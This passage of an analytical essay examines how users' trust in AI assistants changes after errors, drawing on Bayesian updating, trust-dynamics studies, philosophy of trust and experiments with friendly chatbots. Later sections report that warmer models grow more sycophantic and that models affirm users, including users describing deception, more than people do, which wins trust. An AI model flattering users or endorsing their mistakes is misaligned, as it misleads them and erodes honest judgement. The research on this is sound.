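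Even plain errors may have modest effects. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one failure and five, bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well, which would explain why bids were so low even after one failure. Bids moved in the right direction, but they were far too low after one failure and came fairly close to the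 tool's value only after five.

In everyday use, people usually get some feedback on an assistant's advice, but not an immediate correct answer. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a series of decisions before learning how well the whole game had gone. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong, and they tended to blame just one of the advisers. Similarly, someone whose job application fails after an assistant rewrote her CV can't easily tell whether the CV was the reason.

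## When is it reasonable for trust to change little after an error?

When a user notices an error after a long and good record, their trust should change only a little. To judge whether it has changed too little, we need to know how much it would change in someone who weighed the evidence correctly.

### Learning from a record

Suppose an assistant gets each answer right with the same probability r, its reliability. The user doesn't know r, but she can describe her beliefs about it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher over the values she finds more plausible. Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape. When both are 1, the curve is flat, which means she finds every value of r equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.

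If the reliability is r, a right answer has probability r and a wrong one has probability 1 − r. Bayes' rule therefore tells her to multiply the height of the curve at each r by r when she sees a right answer, and by 1 − r when she sees a wrong one. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the height is proportional to

rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹, where a = s + 1 and b = f + 1

Her estimate of the chance that the next answer will be right is the average of r under this curve, which we can call m. To find it, consider the expression rᵃ(1 − r)ᵇ. It is zero at r = 0 and again at r = 1, so its rises and falls in between must cancel out. Its slope at each point is

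rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹ × [a(1 − r) − br]

The part before the brackets is the Beta curve again, so the part inside them must average zero under that curve. This gives a(1 − m) − bm = 0, and so

m = a / (a + b)

The table applies this to a user with a short record and one with a long record.

| Record so far | Estimate | After one more right answer | After one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 10/12 = 0.833 | 11/13 = 0.846 | 10/13 = 0.769 |
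| 95 right, 5 wrong | 96/102 = 0.941 | 97/103 = 0.942 | 96/103 = 0.932 |

The same error lowers the first user's estimate by 6.4 percentage points and the second user's by 0.9. In general, the fall equals the old estimate divided by a + b + 1, so it gets smaller as the record gets longer. The second user is therefore reasonable to change her estimate so little.

### Two ways the count goes wrong

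The formula works only if the user counts correctly. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, but the user notices only half of its errors and counts the rest as successes. She counts 90 of every 100 answers as right, so her estimate settles near 0.90. More experience makes this worse, because she becomes surer of the wrong figure. Missing half the errors also makes assistants harder to tell apart. One that is right 95% of the time will seem right 97.5% of the time, so a real difference of 15 points looks like 7.5.

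Her mistake is counting unchecked answers as correct. If she instead checked 20 answers at random, found 4 errors and counted only those 20 answers, her estimate would be 17/22, or 0.77. The small sample makes this estimate rough, but it isn't biased upwards. Someone who never learns the correct answers, like half of the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments, can't make this estimate.

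The count also becomes misleading if the assistant's reliability changes. Suppose it gets 200 answers right in a row, and then its reliability falls to 60%. After 20 more answers, 12 of them right, a user who counts every answer equally estimates its reliability at 213/222, or 0.96. She has just seen eight errors in 20 answers and still expects only one in 25. She would need almost 200 answers at 60% reliability, nearly 80 of them wrong, before her estimate fell to 0.80.

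A user can avoid this by giving older answers less weight. If she multiplies both a and b by 0.9 before adding each new answer, her 200 successes count for only about 10, and the gap between her estimate and the assistant's new reliability shrinks by a tenth with each answer. After 20 answers, her estimate is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.65.

But if the assistant hasn't changed, forgetting discards evidence that is still useful. She never retains more than about ten answers' worth, so a single error lowers her trust from 0.95 to 0.855 even if the assistant has been excellent for years. How fast she should forget depends on how often the assistant changes, which she may not know unless its maker tells her.

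### How measured trust departs from the formula

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) compared people's trust ratings with this kind of learning. It used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. An automatic detector helped them and was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

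Guo and Yang's model adds a weight w_s to a after each success and a weight w_f to b after each failure, rather than adding 1 in both cases. Guo and Yang estimated both weights and the starting values of a and b for each person. The starting values generally favoured the detector, so people began with a positive attitude. Most people gave failures more weight than successes (w_f > w_s), which is a negativity bias.

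Earlier studies found that failures generally change trust more than successes do, but this alone does not show negativity bias, because the unbiased formula gives the same result whenever the estimate is above one half. In the table, the user with nine right answers and one wrong loses five times as much trust after an error as she gains after a success, although she weighs both equally. The ratio is a/b, which for her is 10/2. Guo and Yang's weights are better evidence of negativity bias because their model accounts for this effect.

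Unequal weights also change where trust ends up. After many trials, the model's estimate approaches

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weight of a failure (w_f) to 50 and the weight of a success (w_s) to 20. With these weights, trust in a detector that is right 90% of the time would settle at 18/23, or 0.78, and more evidence would not change it. Trust below 0.9 isn't necessarily irrational, because participants rated their trust and not the detector's accuracy. Someone who thinks a missed threat does more harm than a correct warning does good may reasonably trust the detector less than 0.9.

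Most people's trust ratings also varied at the start and then settled, as the formula predicts. This probably helps explain why the model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models in which a mistake by the detector has the same effect early and late. Correct counting would also produce some of the growing tolerance of errors that the Eindhoven thesis reports. However, the drone experiment took about an hour and the detector's reliability stayed the same throughout, so it can't show whether settled trust changes again when it should.

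Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types by how well the model predicted their trust ratings and how low those ratings were. The ratings of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model, those of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. The label "Bayesian" is generous, since someone who weighs failures two and a half times as heavily as successes can fit the model perfectly.

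The disbelievers show that distrust can resist evidence too. Suppose one of them starts with a = 1 and watches the detector get 80 of 100 trials right. For his estimate to end below 0.1, he would have to start with b over 700, as if he had already seen the detector fail hundreds of times. It seems more likely that he ignored the record, or thought he was being asked whether he would act on the detector's output without checking it.

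*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same three types, and disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups. Chung and Yang (2024) found all three types again in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, where 130 people used a less accurate detector that was right 62 to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less from the technology, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted. Seven such traits predicted a person's type correctly 70% of the time.

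Chung and Yang's design also shows a weakness of keeping a single count. At 62% reliability, the detector raised 44 alarms, of which 8 were right, and gave 56 all-clears, of which 54 were right. A participant who applied the formula perfectly to all 100 trials would estimate its reliability at about 0.62, which is much too high for the alarms (18%) and much too low for the all-clears (96%). She should have kept separate counts for alarms and all-clears, which would have given her trust what Lee and See call specificity.

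There is less evidence from longer periods. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, asked 53 people to look for soldiers in photographs, with advice from an AI, in five sessions two days apart. Participants got feedback only on the following day. One group saw the scores, another saw six cases with explanations and the correct answers, and the third saw only how they ranked against other participants.

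The researchers then tried to predict trust from ten variables, including feedback and how often the AI had disagreed with the participant. Their best model explained about 70% of the variation in trust, with a typical error of 0.65 on a seven-point scale. Running totals of past events helped somewhat, but most of the predictive power came from participants' initial trust in the AI and their identities. The model explained only 52% of the variation without the initial trust rating and 61% without participants' identities. Removing any other variable reduced the variation explained by about two percentage points at most.

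The group that saw only rankings had little reason to change its first impression, even after 150 photographs, because it learned very little about the AI's accuracy. The researchers also left the first session out of the model because ratings varied so much in it. According to the formula, most of the learning should happen in that session, so the model mostly covers trust that had already settled.

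Expectations seem to matter in other tasks as well. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports that when people tried to spot deepfakes, their willingness to agree with an AI depended on their current trust in it, which depended on how capable they expected it to be.

### Does trust filter evidence by its nature?

Some philosophers think it's a mistake to compare trust with a formula, because trusting someone is incompatible with treating each new piece of evidence about them neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry calls this lack of neutrality "blinkered vision" and traces the idea to Judith Baker and Karen Jones.

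Keren's *Trust and Belief* gives the example of a friend whom you trust to distribute money to the needy. If someone accuses her of embezzling it, you will tend not to believe the accusation. Baker argued in 1987 that you don't reach that disbelief by weighing the evidence of her honesty against the evidence of her guilt, and concluded that we may need to reconsider what makes a belief rational.

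Jones argued in 1996 that trust, an optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, is more like an emotion than a belief. Emotions direct attention. A frightened person notices every noise in the house, and a trusting person notices signs of goodwill and overlooks signs of ill will. Jones warned that trusting "gives rise to selective interpretation, which means that one can be fooled" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

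This may not apply to AI assistants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones held that people can trust agents, "natural or artificial", but can only rely on machinery. The critics whom Everett and colleagues describe hold the same view of machinery. A user who thinks of an assistant as an agent could develop the same selective attention whether or not it is one.

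Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that can be placed in things that aren't agents. An experienced climber trusts her rope in the sense that she no longer thinks about whether it will hold. A beginner may have just as much evidence that ropes don't break, and may already be hanging from one, but still worry. On this account, trusting an information source means being disposed to accept its claims immediately and to dismiss questions about whether to accept them.

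Such trust can survive an error. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend about film trivia and then finding good reason to think she is wrong about who appeared in one film. He would question that claim but still accept her others. His trust would end only if ordinary doubts started to make him reconsider everything she says. Ending it would take stronger reasons than slightly lowering an estimate of her reliability.

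Nguyen distinguishes this from discounting evidence, where someone thinks about whether the source is reliable but gives its errors too little weight. A person with an unquestioning attitude doesn't think about whether the source is reliable, even though she may hold accurate general beliefs about its faults. Nguyen's example is a memory researcher who studies how often memory fails but never doubts what she remembers having for breakfast. In this sense, Sal, the medical student in the Jigsaw interviews, trusted his chatbot until he noticed the figure it had invented, although he said he had never trusted it.

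Nguyen defends the attitude by arguing that nobody has time to question everything. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 1 in 12, which means the user's estimate that an answer is right must be below 0.917. The user with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has an estimate of 0.941, so she shouldn't check. One more error lowers it to 0.932, and she still shouldn't check after that error or a second. A third in a row lowers it to 0.914, and now she should check everything. Her behaviour would look unresponsive to the first two errors and then change abruptly at the third, although she had weighed all three correctly.

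The weakness of this defence is that people learn about an assistant's reliability mainly by questioning its answers. A user who stops checking will notice fewer errors, and if she counts the unchecked answers as right, her estimate of its reliability will drift upwards, as in the earlier example. The operators Muir and Moray studied also monitored automation less when they trusted it more. So an unquestioning attitude can distort the user's evidence even if she weighs the errors she does see without bias.

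### The case for evidence

Evidentialists reply that trust should depend on evidence of trustworthiness, even if it doesn't feel that way to the person trusting. Russell Hardin's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is close to a verbal statement of the Beta formula: a rational truster roughly estimates whether someone will prove trustworthy and corrects the estimate when new evidence arrives. Critics object that such trust is never complete, because the truster always remains open to changing her mind, but most people should want their trust in an AI assistant to be like that. A more serious objection is that people's reasons for trusting are often too numerous and subtle to list. However, a user can respond to a cue without being able to name it.

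Keren tries to explain this apparent filtering without giving up the idea that beliefs should rest on evidence. He argues that trusting someone requires believing that she is trustworthy, and that this belief gives you a reason not to take precautions against her. A shop owner who leaves an employee alone with the till but switches on a camera doesn't trust him, even if she believes he is honest. When someone tells you something, the main precaution is to weigh the other evidence yourself, so trusting her gives you a reason not to. You set some evidence aside because you have already accepted other evidence that she is trustworthy.

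People can't keep relying on each other's trust unless someone has evidence. Keren imagines two people diagnosing the same patient, each of whom believes the diagnosis only because he trusts the other. Once they find this out, neither has a reason to believe it. The same could happen in an office where everybody trusts an assistant because their colleagues seem to.

You may also doubt an accusation against a friend without filtering the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that she would steal, and that someone is five times as likely to make this accusation if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the accusation multiplies the odds of her guilt by five, from 1:99 to 5:99, which raises the probability to about 5%. If you had thought there was a 20% chance that a stranger would steal, the same accusation would raise it to 56%. You would be right to believe the accusation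 against the stranger but not the one against your friend, even though you gave both the same weight. You would be filtering the evidence if you multiplied the odds by five for the stranger but by one for your friend.

Baker's defenders could answer that many people would do just that, and that a friendship in which they didn't would be a poor one. The Stanford entry calls this justification end-directed, meaning that it may be rational to trust your brother because your relationship depends on it, whatever the evidence. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, objects that the value of a friendship can be a reason to treat your friend as innocent, but it can't be your reason for believing that she is, because it has no bearing on whether she is. If you realised that you believed her only for the sake of the friendship, you would find it hard to keep believing her.

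Hieronymi also denies that treating a friend as you would a good thermometer amounts to trusting her, so she isn't a simple evidentialist. But her distinction works well for AI assistants. The good an assistant has done a user, as with Rhonda, may be a reason to keep using it but not to believe its next answer.

Another defence of trusting people beyond the evidence is that it can make them more trustworthy. Parents lend a teenager the car hoping she will live up to their trust, and Victoria McGeer argues that such hope can be rational if the teenager is likely to respond to it. This defence is hard to extend to an assistant, because a user's trust doesn't make its next answer about tax law more likely to be right. The case for trusting beyond the evidence is therefore much weaker for assistants than for friends, although Nguyen's argument from limited time applies to both.

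### A test for error discounting

The formula can help test whether a user's trust is justifiably stable or whether she is discounting errors. Once she has seen the correct answers, an experimenter who knows her record with the assistant can compare the change in her estimate of its accuracy with the change the formula gives for that record. Asking how many of the next 100 answers she expects to be right is better than asking for a trust rating, which also depends on the stakes and her opinion of the company.

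To test whether users give errors too little weight, a study should use a short record or a run of errors. Suppose a user gives an error half the weight it deserves, adding 0.5 to b instead of 1. After 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, one more error lowers her estimate to 0.937 when it should fall to 0.932, a difference too small for any questionnaire to detect. After 9 right and 1 wrong, one more error lowers it to 0.80 when it should fall to 0.77. A study that shows experienced users one error and finds no change therefore provides almost no evidence about how they weigh errors. Ten errors in a row after the long record should lower the estimate to 0.86, while someone who gives each error half weight would still be at 0.90.

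A user whose trust changes less than the formula requires may still have reasons that the formula leaves out, such as a strong belief about the assistant from before the experiment. The experimenter can check by showing her the same errors from a second assistant with the same record, but for which she has no particular liking. If her trust in the second assistant falls more, she is discounting the first one's errors. If it changes equally slowly for both, she may just be cautious about changing her mind. To test whether users are discounting the errors or simply not thinking about them, as Nguyen describes, the experimenter can ask half of the participants to consider what they can infer about the assistant from its errors. An unquestioning user's trust should then change about as much as the formula requires, while the trust of a user who discounts errors should still change too little.

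A user can also check whether she excuses the assistant's errors consistently. If an error doesn't count because the question was badly phrased, correct answers to badly phrased questions should count for more than usual, because they were harder to get right. If she thinks an update has since fixed the fault, she should also give less weight to successes from before the update.

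## Does feeling close to an assistant make users discount its errors?

Users who feel close to an assistant may give its errors less weight than they would give the same errors from an assistant they don't care about. Most of the evidence for this comes from employees and couples, who tend to be lenient toward those they trust. But in other studies, the most committed customers and employees reacted worst to a failure. Researchers have made assistants friendlier to see how users respond, but they have rarely made the same assistants fail.

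### How do people treat lapses by someone they trust?

Robinson (1996), in *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract*, surveyed 125 newly hired managers when they accepted the job, after 18 months and after 30 months. She asked how much they trusted their employer and whether it had kept its promises. Managers who had trusted their employer more at the start were less likely to think after 18 months that it had broken its promises. When they did think so, their trust fell less than that of managers who had started with little trust.

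The trusting managers may have joined better employers, who broke fewer promises and less important ones. But people who give a very high rating in one survey tend to give a less extreme one in the next, so trust should have fallen most among the most trusting managers. It fell less, which makes it more likely that they were being lenient. Some of the leniency may also be missing from the figures. A manager who expected a promotion within a year and got it after 16 months may consider this a delay rather than a broken promise, and so report no breach.

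*Trust and biased memory of transgressions in romantic relationships* (Luchies, Rusbult and colleagues, 2013) describes four studies in which people in dating relationships reported their partner's transgressions and later tried to recall them. Among people whose original reports were similar, those who trusted their partner more remembered the transgressions as fewer, less severe and less consequential. The pattern was weaker for memories of their own transgressions, so trusting people weren't just remembering everything kindly. Relationship satisfaction and commitment didn't explain the pattern either.

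A similar memory bias would distort a user's view of an assistant even if she correctly weighed every error she remembered. Suppose she has checked 100 answers and found 10 wrong. Starting from a uniform prior, she should estimate the assistant's reliability at 91/102, or 0.89. If she forgets half of the errors but none of the correct answers, her estimate will be 91/97, or 0.94. She could reread her old conversations, but these usually show only what the assistant wrote and not which answers turned out to be wrong.

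A good reputation can affect what people do even after they have stopped believing in it. In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward* (Delgado, Frank and Phelps, 2005), people played a game with three fictional partners while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One partner had rescued a woman from a fire, another had tried to sell tiles from the space shuttle Columbia online, and the third, who was morally neutral, had missed a flight that crashed. In each round, participants could keep a dollar or share it. A shared dollar tripled, and the partner either split the money with them or kept it all. All three partners shared half of the time.

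Delgado and Dilmore (2008), in *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*, report that participants initially rated the three partners' morals very differently, but that the ratings no longer differed after 24 rounds with each partner. Participants still shared more often with the "good" partner than with the "bad" one until the end of the game. Sharing cost them money because, if a partner who shared gave back $1.50, it earned 75 cents on average, while keeping the dollar always earned a dollar.

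A strong first impression could justify some favouritism. Someone who began as if she had already seen the good partner share nine times out of ten, and the bad one once in ten, should still expect them to share 61% and 39% of the time, respectively, after all 24 rounds. But if participants had reasoned this way, their ratings of the two partners should also have differed. It seems more likely that they had corrected their opinion but kept sharing out of habit, or that they enjoyed sharing with someone they admired.

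The brain scans are harder to interpret. The caudate nucleus, a region involved in learning from rewards, responded differently to good and bad outcomes when participants played with the neutral partner. The difference was weak with the bad partner and absent with the good one. Delgado and colleagues suggest that moral impressions make people depend less on feedback. But the ratings show that participants learned something from the good partner's behaviour, perhaps in a way this signal doesn't reflect. Participants also weren't close to their partners, because they had only read short biographies. The experiment is therefore more relevant to users who trust an assistant because its maker has a good reputation than to users who have grown fond of it.

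### When closeness makes a failure worse

*The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution on Reactions to Perceived Unfairness* (Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider, 1992) studied employees whose company had laid off some of their colleagues, and city residents who had dealt with the police or courts. Among people who thought the institution had acted unfairly, those most committed to it beforehand turned against it most. This is the opposite of what Robinson found, but the rating scale may explain part of the result, because someone who starts at 6 out of 7 can fall further than someone who starts at 2.

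Close customers can also hold a grudge for longer. Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2009), in *When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate*, followed people who had complained publicly online about a company. Those with a strong prior relationship with the company lost their desire for revenge more slowly than other customers, and their wish to avoid the company grew faster. But the sample included only people angry enough to complain in public, not loyal customers who shrugged off the same kind of failure, so the study can't show whether loyalty usually makes people more or less forgiving.

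*When Good Brands Do Bad* (Aaker, Fournier and Brasel, 2004) reports an experiment in which people used an online photo service for two months. The service presented itself to some users as sincere and to others as exciting, and it told some in each group that it had lost their photo album. Without this failure, users' relationship with the sincere service deepened over time. The failure did more harm when the service had a warm manner. It damaged users' relationship with the sincere service, while users of the exciting service became, if anything, more interested in it.

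These results may be compatible with the leniency of Robinson's managers. By the time an employee says her company treated her unfairly, she has already considered and rejected the excuses. Closeness could make people slower to conclude that someone has betrayed them, and angrier once they do. This also fits Lewicki and Bunker's prediction that under identification-based trust, ordinary lapses matter less and disloyalty matters more.

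The lost album fits less well, because losing data looks like incompetence. Perhaps users felt that a sincere company had promised to look after their photographs. If so, the effect of closeness depends on what users think they have been promised, and they may think an assistant that says it cares about their health has promised more than one that only answers health questions.

### A friendly chatbot that loses money

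*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that comes close to testing whether closeness makes users discount errors. Two groups saw the same successes and failures from chatbots with different manners. In each of seven rounds, 132 students received 100 virtual coins and an investment analysis from a chatbot called Tobi, then decided how many coins to entrust to it. The investments made money in every round except the fourth and sixth. After each result, students rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10.

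Tobi spoke casually to 67 students and called them "friend". It spoke formally to the other 65, referred to itself by name and called them "master". Research assistants in a nearby room typed Tobi's messages from a script, although the students believed they were talking to an AI.

The first loss lowered the friend-like Tobi's rating by 1.53 points on average and the servant-like Tobi's by 2.58, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected a friend's failure to feel like a betrayal.

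The smaller drop in the friend-like group's ratings could mean that this group discounted the loss, or that the servant-like group overreacted to it. The formula for learning from a record gives a rough standard. A student who starts with a uniform prior and sees three gains should expect the next investment to succeed with probability 4/5, and after a loss this should fall to 4/6. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is a drop of 1.33 points, close to the friend-like group's 1.53 and about half of the servant-like group's 2.58. The table compares the average ratings of all the students with the formula.

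| Round | Result | Average trust rating | Formula, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain | 7.40 | 6.67 |
| 2 | Gain | 7.81 | 7.50 |
| 3 | Gain | 8.23 | 8.00 |
| 4 | Loss | 6.18 | 6.67 |
| 5 | Gain | 7.34 | 7.14 |
| 6 | Loss | 5.53 | 6.25 |
| 7 | Gain | 7.06 | 6.67 |

The match may be partly luck, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of success. Still, there is no sign here that students ignored the losses. If anything, their ratings changed more than the formula requires.

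The students' investments give less support to the idea that friendship protects trust. Across both groups, the average investment fell from 76 coins to 71 after the first loss, and the drop was not significantly smaller in the friend-like group. After the second loss, the average rose from 74 to 79 even though trust ratings had just dropped, probably because students were gambling on the last round. Ratings and investments also recovered at similar rates in the two groups after the first loss. At the end of the game, students answered nine questions about whether Tobi had qualities such as being honest, helpful and capable. The average scores were nearly the same, at 3.67 out of 5 in the friend-like group and 3.74 in the servant-like group.

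*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* nevertheless concludes that friendship with AI softens violations of trust and makes recovery smoother, and cites "relatively stable investment behaviors" as evidence. Its tests don't support the claims about investment and recovery. Only one of the four tests of how trust fell and recovered was significant. If the chatbot's role made no difference, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The researchers didn't report whether the groups differed after the second loss, which could have served as a replication. They also call the 0-to-10 rating "affective trust", but students rated only how much they trusted Tobi, not whether they felt any bond with it.

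Even if the difference is real, closeness may not be the cause. Tobi's scripted responses to a loss also differed, with the friend taking a collaborative tone and the servant a humble one. Students may have reacted to these responses rather than to any earlier friendship. Without a third group that used a neutral chatbot, we also can't tell whether "friend" helped or "master" hurt, though students could well have been irritated at being called "master" by software that had just lost their money.

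The clearest difference between the groups appeared before Tobi had a track record. Students entrusted an average of 76 coins to the friend and 66 to the servant in the first round, and 82 and 69 in the second. Their trust ratings after these rounds were about the same in both groups. A friendly manner seems to have increased reliance without increasing stated trust, so a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

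### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

People have little time to become attached to a chatbot over seven rounds of investing. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was. A relationship-seeking model joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and showed interest in the user.

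They controlled this behaviour by changing numbers inside the model, Llama-3.1-70B. At each layer of its processing, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained one further list, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply was warm and the other cold. Adding the vector to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely:

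steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model is steered. Participants talked to a model with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. The researchers used steering instead of written instructions to be friendly or formal because users can undo such instructions by asking for a different style. When simulated users did so, warmth shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale in models with written instructions, but by less than 0.25 in strongly steered models.

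The table compares participants who used warm models (λ above 0) with those who used cold ones (λ below 0). Every measure ran from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
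| Helpful | +0.2 |

Warm models made people feel closer to them, but people did not rate them as more helpful. If affection made people lenient in general, we would expect higher helpfulness ratings too. The plausible range for the difference in those ratings was about −1.9 to 2.3 points, so any such effect was small. This is some evidence that people can separate their fondness for an assistant from their opinion of its usefulness. However, if the warm models' answers were actually worse, rating both kinds of model as equally helpful would itself be lenient.

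The reliance score averages two statements, one about wishing to talk to the AI about problems between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second describes acting on an assistant's output, and it is self-reported rather than observed. A lonely person could score higher just by wanting more conversation.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the model's warmth. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. The emotional group's reliance on the model was 8.6 points higher, although they rated it 4.3 points less helpful. This may be because people can act on personal advice, such as how to sleep better, more readily than on an argument about government policy. It could also reflect growing dependence on a tool that people know to be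 less useful.

Participants' liking for the models and attachment to them were both highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, the strongest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Another possible reason is that very warm models produce claims of lived experience that most users know to be false, which gives users repeated evidence against the models' honesty. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, so the most appealing setting was not far from ordinary.

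They also gave half of the participants a model that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. This had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, though it made it seem slightly more like a friend (3 points). Participants noticed the memory, rating how well the model seemed to remember past conversations at 84 with it and 33 without it. But a warm manner did distort people's judgement of this factual matter. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with warm models rated how well it remembered them 13 points higher than those with cold models did.

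The researchers didn't plant errors or measure how participants responded to any they found. The trial shows that a warm manner creates attachment, but the claim that attached users forgive errors more easily is inferred from research on people. A similar trial could test this claim by having the warm and cold models make the same factual mistakes in the third week and telling all participants the correct answers the next day.

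### Does flattery earn trust?

Warm assistants may also make different errors. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of whether they are right. Its score on a standard test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants later encountered. Within the range used in the trial, its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. So a change that makes users feel closer to an assistant can also make the assistant more likely to endorse their mistakes.

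Users tend to like being endorsed by an assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when the person described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants considered conflicts with other people, including some from their own lives, and received responses from either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic model. Those who received the sycophantic responses became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

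This extra trust needn't come from a bond. Someone who is fairly sure she is right has reason to take agreement as a sign of good judgement. Suppose a user is 80% sure of her view in each of ten arguments with her family, but is right in only five. A flattering assistant agrees with her all ten times, so she expects it to be right 80% of the time. An honest assistant that is always correct agrees five times and disagrees five times. She gives it an 80% chance of being right when it agrees and a 20% chance when it disagrees, so she expects it to be right 50% of the time. She will therefore trust the flattering assistant much more, even though it was right only half the time.

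She makes this mistake without discounting any error, because she never identifies one. The flatterer shares her errors, so she can't detect them by comparing its answers with her own opinion. Most of Bo's participants failed to notice that a chatbot was endorsing their misconceptions. Family arguments rarely have a correct answer to check against, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no authoritative verdict showing that the model was wrong to take their side. The experiments show that agreement increases trust when people can't see the errors. They don't show whether people who have come to trust a flatterer would judge it more leniently after learning that it had misled them.

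In that case, the user may forgive the assistant if she thinks it backed her because it was on her side. But if she concludes that its maker trained it to please her so that she would keep her subscription, she could see the same support as a betrayal.

### Do feelings or judgements predict who follows advice?

If users' feelings about an assistant influence whether they follow its advice, correcting their opinion of its accuracy may not be enough to change what they do. Research on human advisers suggests that trust based on feelings is distinct from trust based on judgement. In *Cognitive and Affective Trust in Service Relationships*, Johnson and Grayson (2005) surveyed clients of financial advisers and could separate the two statistically, finding that each had some causes the other lacked.

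*The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption of Recommendation Agents* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) compared emotional and cognitive trust as predictors of people's willingness to use software. Participants tried online programs that recommend products, then said whether they would use one to aid their own decision or let it decide for them. Emotional trust predicted both intentions even after controlling for cognitive trust. It fully mediated the effect of cognitive trust on willingness to let the program decide, so judged competence had no detectable effect of its own once the model included people's feelings.

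Komiak and Benbasat used "emotional trust" to mean feeling secure and comfortable about relying on the program. Taken at face value, their result implies that an error will stop someone from delegating only if it changes that feeling. But a user can feel comfortable relying on a calculator without being attached to it, mostly because she thinks it is accurate, so it isn't surprising that her judgement of a program affects her decision through this feeling. The result is little evidence about affective trust in the sense of an emotional bond, and it concerns what people intended to do rather than whether they followed any advice.

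The Shanghai experiment and the British trial come closer to showing what a bond might add, because in both, a friendlier manner increased reliance without making people think the AI was more competent. In Shanghai, students entrusted more coins to the friend-like Tobi in the first rounds but didn't consider it more honest or capable at the end. In the British trial, people reported relying slightly more on warm models but didn't find them more helpful. Neither study tested whether participants' feelings explained the increase. Students may have found it awkward to refuse Tobi's suggestions, as people do with salespeople they have no feelings for.

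Affective trust could be the best predictor of who follows advice without making people discount errors. Suppose attached users follow 80% of an assistant's advice and other users follow 60%, and that after a serious error these rates fall to 60% and 40%. Attachment predicts reliance both before and after the error, but the error reduces reliance by 20 points in both groups. If attached users discount errors, their reliance should fall by less than other users' does, say from 80% to 75%, after the same error in the same record. Most studies measure reliance only once, so they can't distinguish a higher level of reliance from a weaker response to evidence.

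### Are liking, attachment and identification the same thing?

"Feeling close" to an assistant can mean at least three things. A user may like it (she enjoys talking to it), be attached to it (she would miss it), or identify with it (she believes it shares her aims and values). These attitudes often occur together between friends, but the four-week trial suggests that liking and attachment can occur separately with an AI.

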